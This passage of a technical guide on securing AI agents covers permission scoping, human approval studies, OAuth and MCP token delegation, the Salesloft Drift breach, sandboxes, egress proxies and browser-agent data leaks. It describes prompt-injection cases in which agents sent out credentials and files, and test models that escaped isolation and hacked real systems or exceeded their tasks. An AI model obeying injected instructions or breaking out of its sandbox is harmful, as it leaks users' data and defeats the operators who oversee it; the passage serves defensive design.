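There is sometimes no single best set of permissions to give an agent for a task. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) constructed tasks from the tables in which Microsoft and Google list what each permission allows. For 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks, there were several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contained another. For example, an agent that needs basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can get it with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and lets the agent change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. A company that mainly fears damage should choose the read-only permission, and one that mainly fears leaks should probably choose the other.

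Permissions can also change during the task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes a monitor that grants a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. The assistant could start with read access to claim 4471, get permission to pay once it has checked the invoice, and lose that permission after the payment. These rules must come from outside the model, because an injection can make the model request more permissions. When no rule covers a request, companies usually ask the user.

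### How carefully people review requests

Frequent requests for approval work only if people read them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between such requests and automatic review that they could barely see or control.

The largest test suggests that users mostly don't reject an agent's dangerous requests. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks with an agent. Researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

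Anthropic was about to make that reviewer the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites a test by other researchers that was less favourable to automatic review. In that test, one product's reviewer approved most of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

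People did better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of them unrequested. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They saw fewer approval prompts than many programmers do, the prompts were in plain language, and more than a third were for suspect actions, which probably kept them alert. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

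Better information helps, as Hossain and colleagues found when they had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
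| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Showing people more facts produced most of the improvement and doubled the time they spent on each decision.

In the earlier example of an insurer receiving 500 malicious emails a year, there was a 39% chance that at least one would succeed. That chance falls only to 35% if handlers approve 86.4% of the resulting requests, as Anthropic's testers did, but to 11% if they approve 24.2%. These figures are rough because the studies used different tasks, but they show that an approval step can be nearly worthless or quite useful depending on its design.

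Asking less often should help too. Anthropic reports that its users reject 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of the difference arises because most single actions are harmless, but a plan also gives people more to judge. The insurer could let the assistant read the claim and draft emails without asking, and have the handler approve only the payment. Ordinary software should write the approval request, since a model that has read a malicious invoice might describe the payment misleadingly. The software can also compare the account number with the garage's registered one and, if they differ, refuse the payment without asking the handler.

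## Agent identities, access tokens and delegation

Before the payment service sends $340 for claim 4471, it checks the access token that came with the request. The token belongs to a principal, which may be the handler, an account that several programs share, or the assistant itself. The insurer chooses the principal when it sets up the assistant. That choice affects how much a thief could take and whether anyone could later work out what happened.

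### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give the assistant access is for the handler to share her password with it or run it on her laptop under her account. The payment service then can't distinguish the assistant from her, so it records that she made the payment. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article, reports that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own credentials. It objects that this undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. If the $340 goes to a stranger, the handler can blame the assistant, and the insurer can't show otherwise.

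Alternatively, the insurer can use a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Developers often reuse an existing one. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines developers who are in a hurry and give a purchasing assistant a shared account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the assistant has bought items outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The company has only chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs to explain why.

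The third arrangement gives the assistant its own identity and uses *delegation*, in which one principal gives another limited permission to act on its behalf. The log can then record both the assistant and the handler it acted for.

| | Handler's login | Shared service account | Own identity with delegated permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | The handler paid | The service account paid | The assistant paid on behalf of the handler |
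| What the insurer can revoke | The handler's login, which also stops her own work | The account, which stops every program that uses it | This assistant's permission to act for this handler |
| How far damage can spread | Everything the handler may do | Everything that any program using the account may do | The delegated task |

In the earlier example, an agent with all of one handler's permissions could pay out $150,000, and one permitted to pay only claim 4471 could pay out $500. If all 340 people in claims who aren't fraud investigators had the same permissions as that handler, a service account with all their permissions combined could pay out $51 million.

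A separate identity alone doesn't achieve this reduction. An agent with its own name and all of the handler's permissions would leave a better log but could still pay out $150,000. Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA and partner agencies therefore recommend giving each agent a distinct identity and tightly limited permissions. The agencies warn that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments that look legitimate in the logs.

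### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let companies connect it to Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. Each connection gave Drift access tokens for that company's Salesforce account.

Attackers stole these tokens and, according to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

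The attackers presented valid tokens, which Salesforce accepted, so they didn't need a prompt injection or a flaw in Salesforce. These were *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them, like the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. They also gave access to much more than a website chat needs. A token that could only add new sales contacts couldn't have been used to export old support messages.

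Shorter access token lifetimes would have given limited protection, because Drift also held *refresh tokens*, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who has the refresh token, or can keep returning to where a company stores its tokens, can replace an access token that expires after an hour. Another option is to tie each token to a private key, so that a program has to prove it holds the key whenever it uses the token. NIST's August article recommends one such method, called DPoP. It stops a thief who has copied only the token, but not one who can also use the key.

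According to NIST's article, long-lived tokens have caused serious incidents for years, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September, a little over a year after the Drift breach.

### How an agent gets a token

*OAuth* is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing her password. Agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) use it too. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows an assistant that fetches a presentation from a file store it has never used.

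Suppose the insurer's assistant needs photos of the cracked windscreen from a garage chain's MCP server. The software around the model is the *client*. An *authorization server* logs the handler in and issues tokens. The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. The client asks the MCP server for the photos without a token. The server refuses, and replies with the address of a document that names the authorization server it trusts.
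2. The client reads that document, fetches the authorization server's description of itself, and notes the authorization server's name.
3. The client identifies itself with a web address, where the authorization server can find a description of the client.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the handler's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains a hash of the secret, the name of the MCP server, and the permission it wants, which is to read photos.
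5. The handler logs in and approves. The authorization server sends a one-time code and its own name back through the browser.
6. The client checks that this name matches the one it noted.
7. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the earlier hash and issues a token.
8. The client repeats its first request with the token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, is meant for this server and covers reading photos, and then sends them.

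Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. The client can handle all eight steps, so the model never needs to see the token. An injection can't make the model repeat a token that was never in its context window, but it can still make the model request a tool call that uses the token.

If the assistant later tries to upload a file, the server refuses and names the missing permission. The client then asks the authorization server for a new token, and the handler may have to approve again. Under the specification, the client requests its earlier permissions along with the new one so it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent's token therefore tends to get broader during a long task, unless somebody limits it.

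### Why a token should work at only one service

Suppose the assistant needs a catalogue of car parts as well as the garage's photos, and that the catalogue and the insurer's payment service accept tokens from the same authorization server. The assistant has to send the catalogue a token. If that token worked for both services, the catalogue's operator could copy it and use it to access the payment service.

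*Audience binding* prevents this. The authorization server names the intended service in the token, and every other service rejects it. Dissanayaka calls the failure to bind tokens this way the most common exploit of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in production. MCP clients must name the intended server when they request a token, and MCP servers must reject tokens meant for anyone else. However, MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that the binding depends on the authorization server supporting it.

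The specification also forbids an MCP server from forwarding a token it has received. Suppose the garage chain keeps its photos with a cloud storage company. If the chain's MCP server forwarded the assistant's token, the request would work only if the storage company accepted tokens meant for other services. Any other service that had received such a token could then use it there too. The storage company's log would also attribute the request to the handler's assistant, although the chain's server sent it.

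The garage's server therefore has to get its own token from the storage company. That token probably covers every photo the garage has, so the storage company can no longer check which ones the insurer may see. The garage's server has to make that check itself, or it becomes a confused deputy, using its own access for someone who lacks it. The rule against forwarding tokens limits the damage from a stolen token, but it makes the garage's own check more important.

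### MCP authorization from 2024 to July 2026

MCP began without any standard for authorization, so each developer had to invent a method. Four revisions have followed.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Added a process based on OAuth | No common method |
| 18 June 2025 | Made clients name the server that a token is for, and defined how a server points to its authorization server | Tokens that worked at several services |
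| 25 November 2025 | Made hashing the client's secret mandatory, and let clients identify themselves by web address | Stolen codes, and clients and servers with no earlier relationship |
| 28 July 2026 | Made clients check which authorization server replied, and use stored credentials only with the authorization server that issued them | Confusion between authorization servers |

In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification allowed a separate authorization server, but its example had the MCP server issue its own tokens. A company that already had a login system would normally prefer to use that system. The June revision made clear that the MCP server checks tokens and the authorization server issues them.

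The July 2026 revision deals mainly with the *mix-up attack*. An assistant may be registered with a dozen authorization servers, and an attacker might run one of them. The attacker tries to make the client treat a code from an honest authorization server as coming from the attacker's server, so that the client sends the code there. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* quotes the specification's designers, who say the attack is more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers. The name check in step 6 counters this attack.

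That check works only if the authorization server includes its name in the reply. Servers should do this but don't yet have to, and if a server neither includes its name nor has announced that it will, the client may continue. The designers expect a later revision to make the name compulsory.

The specification makes authorization optional. A server that runs on the user's computer usually takes its credentials from the local settings, where long-lived keys tend to accumulate. The specification recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them, and it lets developers decide how finely to divide each server's permissions. If a payment server offers a single permission covering all payments, the assistant can't request narrower access.

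According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the latest revision of MCP no longer keeps track of sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished payment, gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary value in a later tool call. The model writes that value, and an injection could make it write somebody else's identifier, so the server also has to check that the identifier belongs to the person named in the token.

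These gaps affect a lot of software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times the number at the start of the year.

### One payment over three hops

Now suppose the insurer divides the work. The claims assistant reads the file and decides what is due, a second agent prepares payments, and the payment service sends the money. The handler's permission passes to the claims assistant, then to the payment agent, then to the payment service.

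Each of these programs must first prove its identity. *Workload identity* identifies a program by how and where it is running, which avoids the need for a stored password that somebody could copy. SPIFFE, a widely used framework, gives each program a name and a certificate. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks details such as which machine the program is on before issuing a certificate, and replaces certificates frequently. WIMSE, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is extending workload identity to programs that run in different organisations' systems.

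It is unclear whether the name should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a discussion of this difference at the IETF's November meeting. The insurer needs to find every copy of a version of the assistant if that version has a flaw, but needs to stop only one copy if just that copy has read a malicious invoice. A useful certificate would therefore identify both the version and the copy.

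**Handler to claims assistant.** The handler logs in and asks the assistant to deal with claim 4471. The authorization server issues a token that lets the assistant read the claim and pay up to $500 on it in the next 30 minutes.

**Claims assistant to payment agent.** The assistant has worked out that the garage is owed $340. It uses *token exchange*, an OAuth extension defined in RFC 8693, to request a token that the payment agent will accept. It sends the authorization server its current token and proof of its own identity. The new token authorizes payment of up to $340 on this claim, lasts five minutes, and doesn't allow access to the file. It names the assistant as the one acting and the handler as the person it is acting for.

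**Payment agent to payment service.** The payment agent exchanges this for a *transaction token*, which describes a single operation. The token contains a transaction number, the handler's identity, the amount and the garage's account number, and expires after a minute. The payment service may involve several programs, such as one that checks for duplicates and one that contacts the bank. They pass the token along unchanged, so none of them can alter the amount. Passing it along doesn't conflict with MCP's rule against forwarding, because the insurer issues the token for all of these internal programs and the token permits only this payment.

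Before paying, the payment service sends a request to a separate policy server, which replies yes or no. AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation standard, defines the format of the request, including who is making it, the action, its target and the circumstances. The insurer can then keep a rule such as "pay only the garage registered for the claim" in one place, instead of writing it into every program.

| Who holds the permission | What it allows | Most that a thief could take |
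|---|---|---|
| Handler | $500 on each of 300 claims | $150,000 |
| Claims assistant | $500 in total on claim 4471, for 30 minutes | $500 |
| Payment agent | $340 in total on claim 4471, for 5 minutes | $340 |
| Payment service | One payment of $340 to the garage, within a minute | Nothing, if the service refuses repeats |

Token exchange does not guarantee this narrowing, because a program can ask for any permissions and the authorization server decides what to grant. The insurer has to configure its server never to issue a token that allows more than the one it replaces.

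### Agents that delegate to other agents

The payment agent could start other agents, perhaps to check the exchange rate on a foreign invoice. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may exist for only minutes and act for several principals within one task. WorkOS, which sells login software, tells companies that NIST treats long chains of agents as an open question, and that anyone who depends on them should "expect to pioneer".

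A token issued under RFC 8693 can list the chain of actors, from the current one back to the first. But under the standard, services should base their decisions only on the current actor and the token's main contents. Earlier actors are listed for information only, so the payment service can log that the claims assistant was involved but shouldn't refuse a payment for that reason. Brauchler's least-trusted-input rule would require the service to take the assistant's involvement into account, because if the assistant has read a stranger's letter, a payment agent acting on its output should be trusted no more than the letter.

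A chain is also hard to cancel because an exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first doesn't necessarily cancel the others. Suppose the insurer revokes the claims assistant's token just after the payment agent has received its own. If the authorization server doesn't check for the revocation, the payment agent could wait almost five minutes, get a transaction token, and have another minute to use it, for a total of almost six minutes. If every token lasted an hour, it would have almost two hours. Short lifetimes therefore help more in a chain than they did against the thieves in the Drift case.

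### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the standards to try. The project would build working examples from commercial products and publish instructions.

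It leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, which is how the claimant's letter reaches the assistant, and agents from untrusted outside sources, such as one a claimant might use to negotiate her claim. Both matter to the insurer. The centre may take up public-facing agents later. Starting where a company controls both the agent and the systems it uses is reasonable, but the resulting instructions will be least helpful where strangers are involved.

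Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent might convey the intent of an action, and what can limit the damage after a prompt injection. They also propose tracking where prompts and data came from so that access rules can take this into account, though none of the standards they list was designed mainly for that.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE has since released a summary through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper wrote "AI".) NIST separately asked for views on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in the replies that NIST's existing identity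 guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

In its August article, which draws on responses to the February paper, NIST puts more emphasis on basic access controls. It argues that companies rushing to deploy agents are bringing back the decades-old problems of shared credentials, long-lived tokens and overly broad access. It also warns against using constant approval requests to compensate for weak permission controls.

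### Valid tokens and unintended payments

The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after standards for agents, has published both sides of this argument. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that agents don't need a fundamentally new model of identity and access. OAuth users have been familiar for years with everything in the July revision, from checking who issued a reply to asking for more permission partway through a task. Tabata thinks companies mainly need to apply it consistently.

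Dissanayaka agrees that most of the process is plain OAuth, but sees a gap. The handler gives her consent once, and the assistant may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways she never pictured. OAuth can show that her permission is valid, but not that the agent "should have wanted" to use it. A reader commenting on NIST's August article similarly argues that a company can lose track of whether the agent is doing what somebody asked for, even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid.

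The Drift breach supports Tabata's view, since narrower and better protected tokens would have prevented most of the damage. The false invoice supports Dissanayaka's view, because if the invoice leads the claims assistant to write the wrong account number, each exchange will produce a properly narrowed token for the wrong payment, and the money will be lost even with an excellent log.

Established standards can close part of this gap. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client ask for permission to make one exact payment, specifying the amount and recipient, instead of payments in general. If the handler approves $340 to the garage's registered account, the token records what she intended, and the payment service can refuse anything else. But she can only approve those details once somebody has worked them out. When she first asks the assistant to deal with the claim,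 she hasn't formed any intention about which account to pay, so no token could record one.

The insurer can get most of the benefit by using two tokens issued at different times. The first lets the assistant read the claim. The second permits the exact payment, and the authorization server issues it only after the handler has seen the amount and account number. This suits payments, which are few and easy to describe. It works less well for emails or searches, where a harmful action can look almost the same as a useful one and nobody wants to approve each one in advance.

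Putting more of a person's intentions into tokens also reduces their privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline needs to know about the seat, and perhaps the medical condition, but not the interview. If the agent also uses the same identifier with every service, those services could combine their records and learn the rest. An insurer that records why each payment happened should therefore keep the explanation in its own log and send the bank only what the bank needs to make the payment.

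## Network limits on agents

A network rule controls whether the insurer's assistant can reach a service, while a token controls what the service will do for the assistant. The network rule works the same way whatever the model has read.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, safeguards that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. A rule blocking the outside address would have prevented the credentials from leaving in all 25 runs.

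Dehghantanha recommends blocking all of an agent's outgoing traffic by default and dividing the internal network so that a misdirected agent can reach only a few systems. If an agent's server can't connect to a personnel database, the agent can't read that database, even with a stolen password.

### From the sandbox to the internet

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which a program can use only the files and connections its operator permits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why both limits are necessary. An agent that can read a secret file and connect anywhere can send the file out, and one that can change any file may be able to change the settings that confine it.

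An agent in a sandbox usually reaches the internet through a *proxy*, a program that receives requests and either forwards or refuses them. simedw (2026), in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, describes a system of this kind at the software company V7. If the insurer's assistant used it to look up a windscreen in a parts catalogue, the request would go through these steps:

1. The assistant's software asks for the catalogue page. It has only a placeholder where the catalogue's password should be.
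2. The firewall lets the sandbox connect to the proxy and nothing else. It even blocks the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address, because an agent could hide data in the names it looks up.
3. The proxy checks a short-lived token that identifies this run of the assistant and its permissions.
4. It checks that the catalogue is on this run's list of allowed destinations.
5. It looks up the catalogue's address itself, and refuses if the address belongs to a private network.
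6. It can also inspect the request, for example to allow reading but not uploading.
7. It replaces the placeholder with the real password and forwards the request.

The firewall forces traffic through the proxy. It can allow connections to a company's server, but it can't detect which account a request uses or what the request does there. To detect these, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and every tool in the sandbox then has to accept the proxy's security certificate. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic by default. It checks only the destination's name, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that a program inside may be able to disguise where it is connecting.

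The list of allowed destinations can be very short. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent can reach only a name lookup service, a gateway to its tools and one model provider. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's agents, which have a separate list for each role. Research agents can reach a code repository, for example, and operations agents can reach a messaging service. Programming agents tend to need longer lists because they download software from many places. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested them with a list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web.

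Sandboxes also reduce approval requests. In Anthropic's internal use, they cut requests by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask before each command that stayed within its limits. But with people reviewing fewer requests, mistakes in the list become more serious.

### Allowed destinations with many customers

Claude's sandbox has to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers, but anyone can open an Anthropic account. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. He wrote in *Claude Pirate*, a post on Embrace The Red, that Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic said that was a mistake and that such leaks were in scope.

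The leak was still possible in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak with a folder of confidential property documents. The proxy had correctly identified the destination as Anthropic but hadn't checked whose account would receive the files.

Anthropic has since added a proxy that forwards a request to its servers only if the request carries the token for the user's own session. Rehberger had suggested this kind of restriction. Anthropic says it used to think of the list as a filter on destinations, and now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function available at that destination.

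Other companies' products have had the same problem. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant. An attacker's email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form. The software allowed images from docs.google.com, where anyone can create a form. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly. EchoLeak also sent data out through an approved service.

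A proxy that inserts the credentials itself, like V7's, should prevent uploads to a stranger's account, since it would overwrite the attacker's credentials with the company's. But it wouldn't have stopped the attack in the GitHub demonstration, where the agent published private data through the user's own account, so the proxy also has to limit what the agent can do with that account. On the web version of Claude Code, for example, a proxy lets the agent send code changes only to the branch (the working copy of a project) the user chose, which is much narrower than permission to use github.com.

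### Software already behind the firewall

A firewall at the edge of the insurer's network can't check a connection between two programs on the same laptop, because that traffic never reaches it. A sandbox on the laptop can check some of this traffic, but often not all of it. Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, covers the commands the agent runs. It doesn't cover MCP servers on the user's machine or *hooks*, which are commands that run automatically at set points. Both have the user's full access.

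Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted it. In the simplest case, the project's settings contained a hook, which ran as soon as the user opened the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer, and now advises developers to treat project files and connections from the same machine like requests from the internet.

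Many programs meant to accept connections only from their own machine, such as Ollama, don't require a login. On a Mac, a user can change a setting to let sandboxed commands connect to local programs, perhaps to test a website. Anthropic's documentation warns that the setting allows connections to all of them, and that one without a login can then act for the agent outside the sandbox. The same thing can happen inside a company network. Many cloud machines can get temporary credentials from an internal address that provides them to any program on the machine. V7's proxy refuses connections to private addresses partly for this reason. The lasting remedy is to require a login on internal services too, as zero trust does.

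Putting the whole agent in a virtual machine closes more of these routes. The first version of Claude Cowork worked this way, but companies found that their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved local MCP servers back outside it, partly because some had to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which of these servers to allow.

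### Services shared between zones

Ten agents might each run in a separate zone, with no direct connections between zones, but all read and write files in one shared store. The firewall permits ten connections, one from each zone to the store. Any agent can leave a file for any of the other nine, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 one-way routes between agents. A reviewer who checks only for direct connections between zones would miss these routes.

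These routes matter because agents can pass on instructions as well as data. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) count communication between agents as one of five boundaries where isolation can fail, and cite research in which one compromised agent spread malicious instructions to others. A company can close the routes by giving each zone its own copy of the store, or by letting agents read files that only ordinary software can write.

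In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a supposedly isolated test environment had reached the internet through a shared internal service and then broken into Hugging Face. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this "bad design" and a classic failure of segregation. He argues that security engineers have struggled with sandboxes for over 30 years and so plan for them to fail. InfoQ (2026) reports that some commentators suspected "rogue AI" was a marketing term for escapes and misconfigurations.

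Other experts thought that standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that developers may have to test these models on completely disconnected systems, according to *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The two views are compatible, because the shared service was an ordinary weakness, but a capable model can search for such weaknesses persistently and at little cost. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

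According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents in the institute's test runs went beyond their task using internet access that it had deliberately given them.

### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

People keep their bank, their email and a stranger's website open in the same browser. The *same-origin policy* stops a script on one site from reading data on another. An *origin* is a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. If the handler has the claims system open in one tab and a garage's website in another, a script on the garage's page can't read the claim, because the two pages have different origins. The policy doesn't stop the handler from copying text between the tabs herself.

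A *browser agent* operates a web browser for a user. She might ask it to check an insurance claim on one site and then fill in a garage's online form on another. The claim's text, including any bank details, stays in the agent's context window. If the garage's page contains an instruction to enter the customer's bank details, the agent may type them into the form. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read another site's data. A network rule doesn't help either, since the agent needs access to both sites.

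*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an early test in which researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions on a web page and asked Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, to summarise the page. The instructions led Comet to act on other sites, for example by fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often this kind of leak happens. In each run, an agent first did a task on a page with private information, such as an insurance account. It then did a task on a second site, where an attacker had planted instructions to reveal that information. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information that the attacker wanted. They tried 50 combinations of sites, three times each, on the commercial browsers:

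| Browser | Model | Leaks in 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 99 (66%) |
| Perplexity Comet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (67%) |
| Perplexity Comet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 (61%) |

The pages were imitations, and newer models have come out since. Atlas leaked more often when the attacker had more control over the second site. It leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker could write the whole form, but in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post.

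Leaks can also happen without an attacker. The open-source browser BrowserOS copied private data between sites every time one site's page appeared inside another's and the user asked for a summary of everything on the page. It never did so when it visited the two sites in turn and neither contained an attack.

BrowserOS's developers use the system prompt to warn its agent about prompt injection. With GPT-5.4, the agent still leaked data in 3% to 100% of attacks, depending on the sites. Wang and colleagues therefore built SOPGuard, which labels what the agent reads by origin, carries the labels over to what the agent writes, and asks the user before labelled text goes to a different origin. It stopped every leak in their tests and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%. But users would have to read its warnings carefully, and a claims handler who often copies claim details into garages' forms would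 see many.

A browser agent can also approve access requests in the user's name. In the process for issuing MCP tokens, the handler logs in through her browser and approves the assistant's access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes text on web pages that makes browser agents approve access their task didn't require. If this happened in the handler's browser, the authorization server would record her consent although she never saw the request. The paper proposes that the server compare the requested access with the user's task before granting it. A simpler precaution is to run the browser agent in a separate browser that isn't logged in to the claims system or the authorization server.

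### Splitting the insurer's assistant

To write its own list of allowed destinations, the insurer can start from what the assistant does:

| Function | Destination |
|---|---|
| Produce text | Model server |
| Read the claim and the guidance | Document search |
| Get photos of the damage | Garage chain's MCP server |
| Check the price of a windscreen | Parts catalogue |
| Reply to the claimant | Email service |
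| Pay the garage | Payment agent |

Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* suggests asking what untrusted content a sandbox receives, what sensitive data it holds, and how it can communicate with the outside. These questions are based on Willison's "lethal trifecta". An assistant with all six destinations reads strangers' letters, holds customers' details, and can contact the garage, the catalogue and anyone with an email address, so an injection could make it send out the whole claim file.

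The insurer can divide the work between a claims agent and a lookup agent. The claims agent reads the file but has no outside connection. The lookup agent contacts the garage and the catalogue but can't search the insurer's documents. After the handler has read the emails, ordinary software sends them to the address on the claim.

| | Claims agent | Lookup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Model server, document search, payment agent | Model server, garage, parts catalogue |
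| Private data it holds | The claim file | Claim number, windscreen type |
| What it can leak through lookups | Its choice of windscreen type | Claim number, windscreen type |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the information that it may pass on. The claims agent also needs information that it may not pass on, so it gets no outside connection.

The connection between the two agents needs a limit as well. If the claims agent could send the lookup agent free text, an injection could put a customer's bank details in the message. Suppose that it can instead choose only from a list of 200 windscreen types, and that ordinary software supplies the claim number. Each choice can then carry at most

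log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits

of hidden information. A nine-digit number takes about 30 bits, so an injected agent could still leak one in four lookups, to somebody who could see the lookup agent's requests. Allowing one lookup per claim, and starting each claim with an empty context window, would prevent this.

The lookup agent's replies are also untrusted because it has read outside pages. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a helper's output more than a web page because the output came from the company's own system, and that this gives an attacker a new way in. The lookup agent should therefore return a price as a number rather than a written report, and the claims agent should treat writing in the garage's photos like any other outside text. The two agents must not share a notes file, and the model server must keep their prompts separate. Otherwise, data can pass between them through the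 shared file or server.

The split slows some claims. If the garage asks a question whose answer is in the claim file, neither agent can reply alone, so the handler has to step in. The split also doesn't prevent harm from a false account number in the invoice, since the claims agent still reads the invoice and can contact the payment agent.

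## Controls that follow the data

The false account number on the invoice gets through because the payment agent receives the number without a label showing whether it came from the garage or from the insurer's own records. With *information-flow control*, software labels each piece of data by source or secrecy, copies the labels to anything made from that data, and checks them before the result can leave the system or change anything.

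*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. She arranged labels in a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Software gives that label to anything it makes from two items with those labels.

### Secrecy and integrity labels

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. In the simplest version it is either trusted or untrusted, and labels combine by the least-trusted-input rule. A secrecy label can be a list of the people who may read the data. If a text draws on two items, only people on both lists may read it, as with the intersection rule for fine-tuned models. Writing ⊔ for the combination:

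(trusted, {Ann, Bob, Cy}) ⊔ (untrusted, {Bob, Cy, Dee}) = (untrusted, {Bob, Cy})

Kolluri and colleagues use two rules for tool calls:

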